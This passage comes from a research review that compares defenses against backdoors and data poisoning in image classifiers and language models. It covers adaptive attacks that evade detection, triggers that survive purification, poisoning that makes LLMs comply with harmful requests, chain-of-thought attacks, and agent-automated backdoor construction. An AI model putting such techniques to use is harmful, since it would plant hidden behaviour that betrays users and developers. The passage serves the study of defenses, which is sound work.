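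A fairer test is to replace ABL's isolation step with CD. Huang and colleagues unlearned the 2.5% of images with the smallest masks and trained on the 70% with the largest, leaving out the uncertain ones. Averaged over 11 attacks and five architectures, this gave a lower attack success rate than ABL's own isolation step. They show the gain only in a plot, so its exact size is unclear.

They also tried three kinds of adaptive attack:

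- **A larger or more visible trigger.** This makes the masks bigger, but the trigger has to be about as large as the main object to escape detection, and a person would then notice it.
- **A weaker attack.** Poisoning fewer images or making the trigger fainter also hampers CD, especially when Blend's second picture has an opacity below 2%. The attack then succeeds less often.
- **A different training objective.** The attacker trains the network to be equally sensitive to every pixel of a poisoned image. AUROC stayed above 80% for patch triggers, Blend and Dynamic. Triggers that change an image's style did produce larger masks, but their success rate fell to 40% or less.

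The third attack requires control of training, which the attacker doesn't have in this setting. The second seems the most practical, since an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only some of the time.

Images that nobody has tampered with can also have small masks. Huang and colleagues applied CD to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. For each attribute, they took the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks and looked for other attributes that were unusually common among them. For gender, these were blond hair and heavy makeup, a known bias of the dataset. The network had learned a shortcut from ordinary data, much as it learns a trigger. CD can therefore help find bias, but a defender who deletes every image it flags may also delete many genuine ones.

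### Are backdoors always easier to learn?

ABL and CD both assume that a backdoor is simpler than the real task. Li and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because an attacker whose trigger is hard to learn would have to poison much more data. Later studies suggest that whether the backdoor is simpler depends on the dataset, how the attacker assigns labels, and the kind of training.

In *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), Pu, Chen and colleagues tested ABL on four datasets with 5% of the training data poisoned. After ABL, the average success rate of five attacks was 28.72% on CIFAR-10 and 60.49% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of 9,469 larger photographs. The Blend attack's success rate ranged from 0% on one dataset to 79.22% on another. Pu and colleagues explain that networks learn a backdoor at different speeds on different datasets. If the network hasn't learned the backdoor before ABL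 sets images aside, ABL sets aside clean ones and unlearns those instead.

The Imagenette results fit this explanation, since average clean accuracy fell from 94.14% to 47.46%. The explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where ABL left SIG with a 48.35% success rate, compared with 0.09% in the original paper, yet clean accuracy didn't fall. Different settings may be part of the reason. Pu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5 and unlearned for five epochs instead of 20. They were also promoting a rival defense, which reached 0.53% on CIFAR-10. They justify using one setting for every attack by arguing that a real defender can't know which attack to expect. That is fair, but the original ABL tests also used a single setting.

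They included three adaptive attacks that tie the backdoor to the network's normal behavior. One way is to leave the correct label on some images that carry the trigger, so that the trigger alone no longer predicts the target class. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded 51.27% of the time without a defense and 50.26% after ABL.

ABL's second observation, that poisoned examples share a target class, fails if several attackers poison the same data. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten different triggers into CIFAR-10, each on its own 1% of the training set. They assigned labels in three ways, giving all the triggers the same target class, labeling each poisoned image as the class after its true one, or choosing targets at random. In the random case, each trigger presumably had its own fixed target, because the network couldn't otherwise have predicted the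 target nearly 100% of the time for several triggers.

The triggers coexisted easily. Attack success rates, averaged over four architectures, were 98.50% with one target, 88.04% when the target was the next class and 86.40% with random targets. Li and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors using 500 clean images. The table gives the average attack success rates that remained after four of their five removal methods.

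| Defense | One target | Next class | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% |
| Finetuning | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% |
| Fine-Pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% |
| NAD | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% |

Li and colleagues didn't test ABL on its own here, but it would probably isolate images with the triggers that the network learns fastest and leave images with slower-learned triggers in the training data. In a preliminary test, combining unlearning with ABL or other defenses reduced attack success to 3% or less, but they don't specify which way of assigning labels they used.

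The next-class attack is especially relevant to the shared assumption because the network can't use the trigger alone. It has to recognize the object before it can name the following class, so this backdoor is no simpler than the real task. Networks still learn it, but they need much more poisoned data. When the ten triggers together covered 1% of the training set, the next-class attack succeeded 38.43% of the time, compared with 82.93% for a single target. At 0.2%, the figures were 2.97% and 33.25%. This supports a weaker form of the original argument, that attackers can make a backdoor harder to learn but need more poisoned data to do so.

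### Data without class labels

The assumption holds less well for CLIP, which trains a network on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP has no fixed classes. Its loss is low when a picture's internal representation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the same batch. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning just 0.01% of the pairs. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested how well ABL and CD detect poisoned pairs, using 2.3 million pairs from the CC3M dataset.

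They compared both with general-purpose outlier detectors. One of these, SLOF, takes the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbor in the network's representation space, divides it by the same distance for each of the image's k nearest neighbors, and averages the ratios. A high score means the image is much more isolated than its neighbors. The table gives AUROC for three attacks on two image networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

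| Attack | Network | ABL | CD | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 27.86% | 97.17% | 99.86% |
| Clean-label patch | ResNet-50 | 63.50% | 48.68% | 97.10% |
| Blend | ResNet-50 | 60.07% | 99.64% | 99.88% |
| Patch | ViT-B/16 | 29.19% | 8.40% | 96.42% |
| Clean-label patch | ViT-B/16 | 57.78% | 50.30% | 71.48% |
| Blend | ViT-B/16 | 65.43% | 96.36% | 88.43% |

ABL scored at most 65.43% in the 20 tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is too noisy, because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. But noise alone would give about 50%. A score of 27.86% means that the poisoned images usually had a higher loss than the clean ones, the opposite of the pattern ABL relies on. CD's 8.40% is a similar reversal, with poisoned images needing larger masks than clean ones.

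SLOF works because poisoned pairs are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in a batch of 1,024 pairs, so its nearest neighbors are clean images that are far away. SLOF took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for CD. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that scored highest on a related detector and retrained the ResNet-50 model, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Clean accuracy hardly changed, partly because CC3M contains many useless images, such as notices that a picture is no longer available.

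Huang and colleagues also searched the original CC3M data and found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They suspected an accidental backdoor and used a version of Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger from two models. The trigger succeeded 92.38% of the time on their own model and 98.92% on a public one trained on a larger dataset. These rates alone are weak evidence of a backdoor, because this kind of search can also find a pattern that misleads a clean network. The stronger evidence is that they report recovering the birthday cake pattern from both models.

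## Do the defenses hold up in outside tests and in language models?

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced the defenses. Researchers outside Ma's group have since compared NAD and ABL with rival methods under the same conditions. RNP and CD have had much less testing of this kind.

### Shared tests on images

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 16 defenses against 12 attacks on four image datasets and four architectures, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the whole training set. They found that a higher poisoning rate can make an attack easier to remove. With NAD, plain finetuning and Fine-Pruning, attack success first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply.

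They explain this with Turner's clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean finetuning images correctly, so more training on them barely changed it. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and finetuning changed it much more. The difference was larger for ABL, which unlearns the examples a network learns fastest. At 5%, none of the 500 images ABL isolated had the trigger, so it unlearned clean images and left the backdoor in place. At 10%, all 500 had the trigger.

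The example probably exaggerates the effect. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the whole set alters every image in the target class. The network never sees a clean image of that class, which could explain most of the drop from 99% to 92%. But ABL's failure at a 5% poisoning rate is still a weakness. In the group's own tests, ABL worked even when only 1% of the data was poisoned, though those tests used other attacks.

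Wu and colleagues also checked ABL's premise that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. This was usually true, especially with high poisoning rates and strong triggers. But in some BadNets runs, the loss fell more slowly on the poisoned images, though the network eventually learned the backdoor. Wu and colleagues suspect that the small patch BadNets uses as a trigger often doesn't remain intact through the random changes made to images during training.

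NAD was sensitive to β, the weight on matching the teacher's attention. A large β greatly reduced clean accuracy, while a small one left the Blend backdoor working. The original NAD paper chose a separate β for each attack, and this result makes that choice look more important. ABL was less sensitive to its main setting. BackdoorBench's software also includes RNP, but the analysis of poisoning rates does not cover it.

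### Does a purified model still have the backdoor?

Three members or collaborators of the BackdoorBench team asked what is left inside a model after a defense has lowered the attack success rate. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared three versions of each network: the backdoored one, the purified one and a clean one. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar their activations were in each pair of networks. For one layer, the score is

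(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA),

where S_DA is the similarity between the purified and backdoored networks, S_CA is the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, and S_AA compares the backdoored network with itself. The final score averages over the layers. It is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. If S_DA is 0.8, S_CA is 0.3 and S_AA is 1, the layer scores about 0.71.

Purified networks often had high scores even when the original trigger had almost stopped working. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is still present but dormant. To test this, they looked for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again, without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range. The table shows the results for NAD on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training set poisoned and 5% clean defense data.

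| Attack | Before NAD | After NAD | After NAD, adjusted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 1.96% | 94.78% |
| Blend | 99.76% | 47.64% | 99.82% |
| Input-Aware | 99.30% | 0.92% | 93.80% |
| LF | 99.06% | 75.47% | 99.41% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 70.77% | 99.72% |
| Trojan | 99.99% | 5.77% | 96.38% |
| WaNet | 98.90% | 0.73% | 96.21% |
| Average | 98.26% | 29.04% | 97.16% |

The attacker in the last column can see the purified network's weights. An attacker who could only send the network images and read its scores succeeded 54.04% of the time on average.

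Such changes can mislead a clean network too, so Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on clean networks as a control. On CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, the attack with access to the weights succeeded 85.00% of the time on clean networks and 93.92% on purified ones, averaged over all the attacks and defenses. Without access to the weights, the rates were 56.98% and 59.93%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial changes. The evidence for a dormant backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, the attack with access to the weights succeeded 39.76% of the time on clean networks and 71.04% on purified ones.

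The middle column is more useful for judging NAD because it covers only the original triggers. NAD nearly eliminated four of the attacks but left the other three working about half the time or more. Its 29.04% average is four times the 7.22% in the original paper, which also used 5% clean data. Blend's success rate was 47.64%, compared with 4.0% in the original paper. Newer defenses did much better, with averages of 2.09% for SAU and 4.35% for FT-SAM. But Wu helped develop both, and Zhu helped develop FT-SAM, so the comparison with NAD isn't entirely neutral.

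### Larger datasets and default settings

*SoK*, a wider review by a separate group of European researchers (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses that appeared at nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defense, and about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run. Most didn't discuss what happens when a defender applies the method to a clean model.

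Ma's group did better than this on some points. The NAD, RNP and CD papers all include adaptive attacks, and the ABL paper reports accuracy on unpoisoned data. But CIFAR-10 dominates their tests too. Although ABL dates from 2021, it is the newest of the five defenses that other papers most often use as baselines.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using each defense's default settings. The experiments covered NAD and ABL but not RNP or CD. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over attacks and four architectures. Without any attack or defense, the networks averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

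| Share of training set poisoned | NAD, CIFAR-100 | ABL, CIFAR-100 | NAD, ImageNet | ABL, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.3% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 69.7% |
| 0.5% | 65.1% | 70.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 64.5% | 64.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 53.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 17.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

NAD was one of the best methods on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, it cut the attack success rate to between 10% and 18% while keeping accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after NAD was between 20.5% and 33.2%, depending on the poisoning rate. NAD cut the success rate of simple triggers on that dataset to 1% or less, but the clean-label attack Narcissus was much harder to remove.

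On ImageNet, NAD reduced the network's accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes or giving every image the same label. ABL did the same whenever the data contained any poison. It did no harm when the data was clean, which is odd because ABL unlearns the images it isolates whether or not they are poisoned. The unpoisoned runs may not have gone through the same unlearning.

Such a complete collapse suggests that the default settings, chosen for much smaller images and fewer classes, are wrong for ImageNet. The ABL paper had reported a loss of only about three points on a subset of ImageNet. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they are. Still, a real defender can't use the attack success rate to choose better settings. Only Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the data before training starts,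 worked well on ImageNet.

The review also found that results can vary a lot by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defenses. A small difference between methods in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### What changes in a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has no fixed list of classes, so a defender may have no target class to find. The attacker may want the model to refuse a request, praise a certain company or give dangerous instructions, and many different answers could achieve that goal. Neural Cleanse therefore has no classes to search, and RNP's way of exposing the target class has no obvious equivalent in language models.

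The trigger can be a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a whole topic. If it is a topic, the poisoned text may contain nothing unusual for a filter to catch. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that methods that change pixels gradually need adapting for text, which consists of separate tokens. It also notes that attackers have more opportunities because developers train a language model in several stages, including pretraining on general text, training on instructions and training on human feedback.

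Attack success is also harder to measure in language models. An image classifier either gives the target label or doesn't, and a clean one rarely gives it by mistake. But a clean language model may also recommend a famous brand or comply with a harmful request, so the attack success rate means little without knowing how often a clean model does the same.

### The group's benchmark for language models

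Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, tested eight attacks on models including GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. This is the group's own work, and it covers four kinds of attack:

- Data poisoning adds altered examples to the data used for finetuning.
- Weight poisoning edits the model's weights directly.
- Hidden-state attacks change the model's internal activations while it runs.
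- Chain-of-thought attacks put misleading worked examples into the prompt, so that the model copies a false step in its reasoning.

The last two don't train anything into the model, so they are not backdoors in the sense used for image classifiers.

Data poisoning was the most reliable type of attack. The next table shows average results for five such attacks. "Steering" means giving a slanted opinion on a topic, "refusal" means declining an ordinary request, and "harmful" means complying with a request the model should refuse (also called jailbreaking).

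| Model | Steering, with trigger | Refusal, with trigger | Harmful, original model | Harmful, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 84% | 21% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B | 57% | 90% | 11% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 82% | 34% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 85% | 84% | 89% |

The original Mistral model already complied with 84% of harmful requests, so the attack's 89% is only a small increase. The effect on Llama-2-13B is much clearer. After poisoning, it complied 10% of the time without a trigger and 90% of the time with one.

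Larger models were less vulnerable to weight poisoning but more vulnerable to chain-of-thought attacks. Weight poisoning worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 but much less well on the Llama models. In one test of sentiment classification, the trigger raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B only from 48.07% to 60.69%. On school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought attacks produced the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time with Llama-2-7B and 84.4% with Llama-3-70B. More capable models are more vulnerable to these attacks because a model has to follow the false step and then calculate correctly to reach the attacker's answer.

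### Which defenses carried over?

Li and colleagues tested seven defenses against data poisoning, but not NAD, ABL or RNP. Two of the seven, finetuning and pruning, also appear in the image work. One of the seven used GPT-4 to detect prompts containing a trigger, which it did poorly. The table shows average attack success on Llama-2-7B for the other six defenses.

| Defense | Refusal | Harmful requests |
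|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Lower-precision weights | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Finetuning | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |

The paper's defense results list 96.14% as the rate for harmful requests without a defense, but this seems to be a copying error. Its main results list the same figures under sentiment classification and give 84.24% for harmful requests. If 84.24% is the correct baseline, every defense except CleanGen made almost no difference to the rate for harmful requests.

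After finetuning on just 100 clean instructions and answers, refusal attacks still worked 37.99% of the time, about as often as image attacks did after finetuning in the original NAD tests. More thorough finetuning might work better, as it did for images. Pruning half of the weights damaged the model's general ability. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.66 to 11.93.

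The temperature result may also be misleading. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and the setting that worked best against refusals was 3.0, which is very high. The model may avoid the fixed refusal only because its answers have become incoherent. Perplexity would not reveal this, because changing the temperature does not change the model itself.

The two strongest methods were designed for language models. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text. CROW finetunes the model so that its internal activations stay consistent from layer to layer. Ma's collaborator Yige Li helped develop CROW, but Ma did not. Ma earlier worked with Zhiyuan Zhang and others on *Fine-mixing* (2022), which blends a backdoored language model's weights with those of the clean model it came from and then finetunes the result.

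Li and colleagues give two reasons why harmful requests are the harder case. A refusal backdoor usually produces the same sentence every time, so the defense has a fixed link between trigger and response to break, while answers to harmful requests vary widely. Finetuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which helps the attacker. They warn that success against refusal backdoors can give a false sense of security.

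### Automated attacks and agents

The group's next study, *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a more natural trigger and automated the attack. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps, chose the trigger, wrote the poisoned examples and started the finetuning. The researchers tested three goals: favoring a brand, stating falsehoods about a subject and slanting a peer review. They report success rates above 90% on models including Llama-3 and GPT-4o.

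In the brand recommendation tests, the attack succeeded much less often when less of the finetuning data was poisoned. With 20% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 96.34% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 94.16% on Mistral-7B and 94.66% on Qwen-2.5-7B. With 1% poisoned, the success rates were 60.67%, 46.29% and 30.84%, respectively.

At the 20% rate, a simple BadNets-style phrase at the start of the prompt did slightly better than the automated backdoors on all three models. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' description of the automated backdoors as more effective than handmade ones. The advantage of automation is that the poisoned text looks normal. It scored 5.00 for stealth, while the older attacks scored between 2.00 and 3.70.

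Existing defenses, including finetuning, pruning and CROW, often left attack success above 60%. In the earlier benchmark, CROW had reduced the success of refusal attacks to 4.66%. This difference fits the group's explanation that a backdoor is harder to remove when it produces varied answers than when it produces a fixed one.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) extends this kind of testing to models that take both pictures and text, with triggers in either or both. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tests attacks on agents. An agent makes a plan, looks up stored memories, uses tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results into its next step, so a trigger that enters at one point can reappear later. With a GPT-based model, triggers persisted through later steps in 43.58% of attacks on planning, 77.97% of attacks on memory and 60.28% of attacks on tool use. Memory may be the most exposed because an agent can retrieve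 the same poisoned entry repeatedly. These figures measure how often the trigger persists, not how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in all these studies. Their results are hard to predict because greater capability made weight poisoning less effective in BackdoorLLM but made chain-of-thought attacks more effective.
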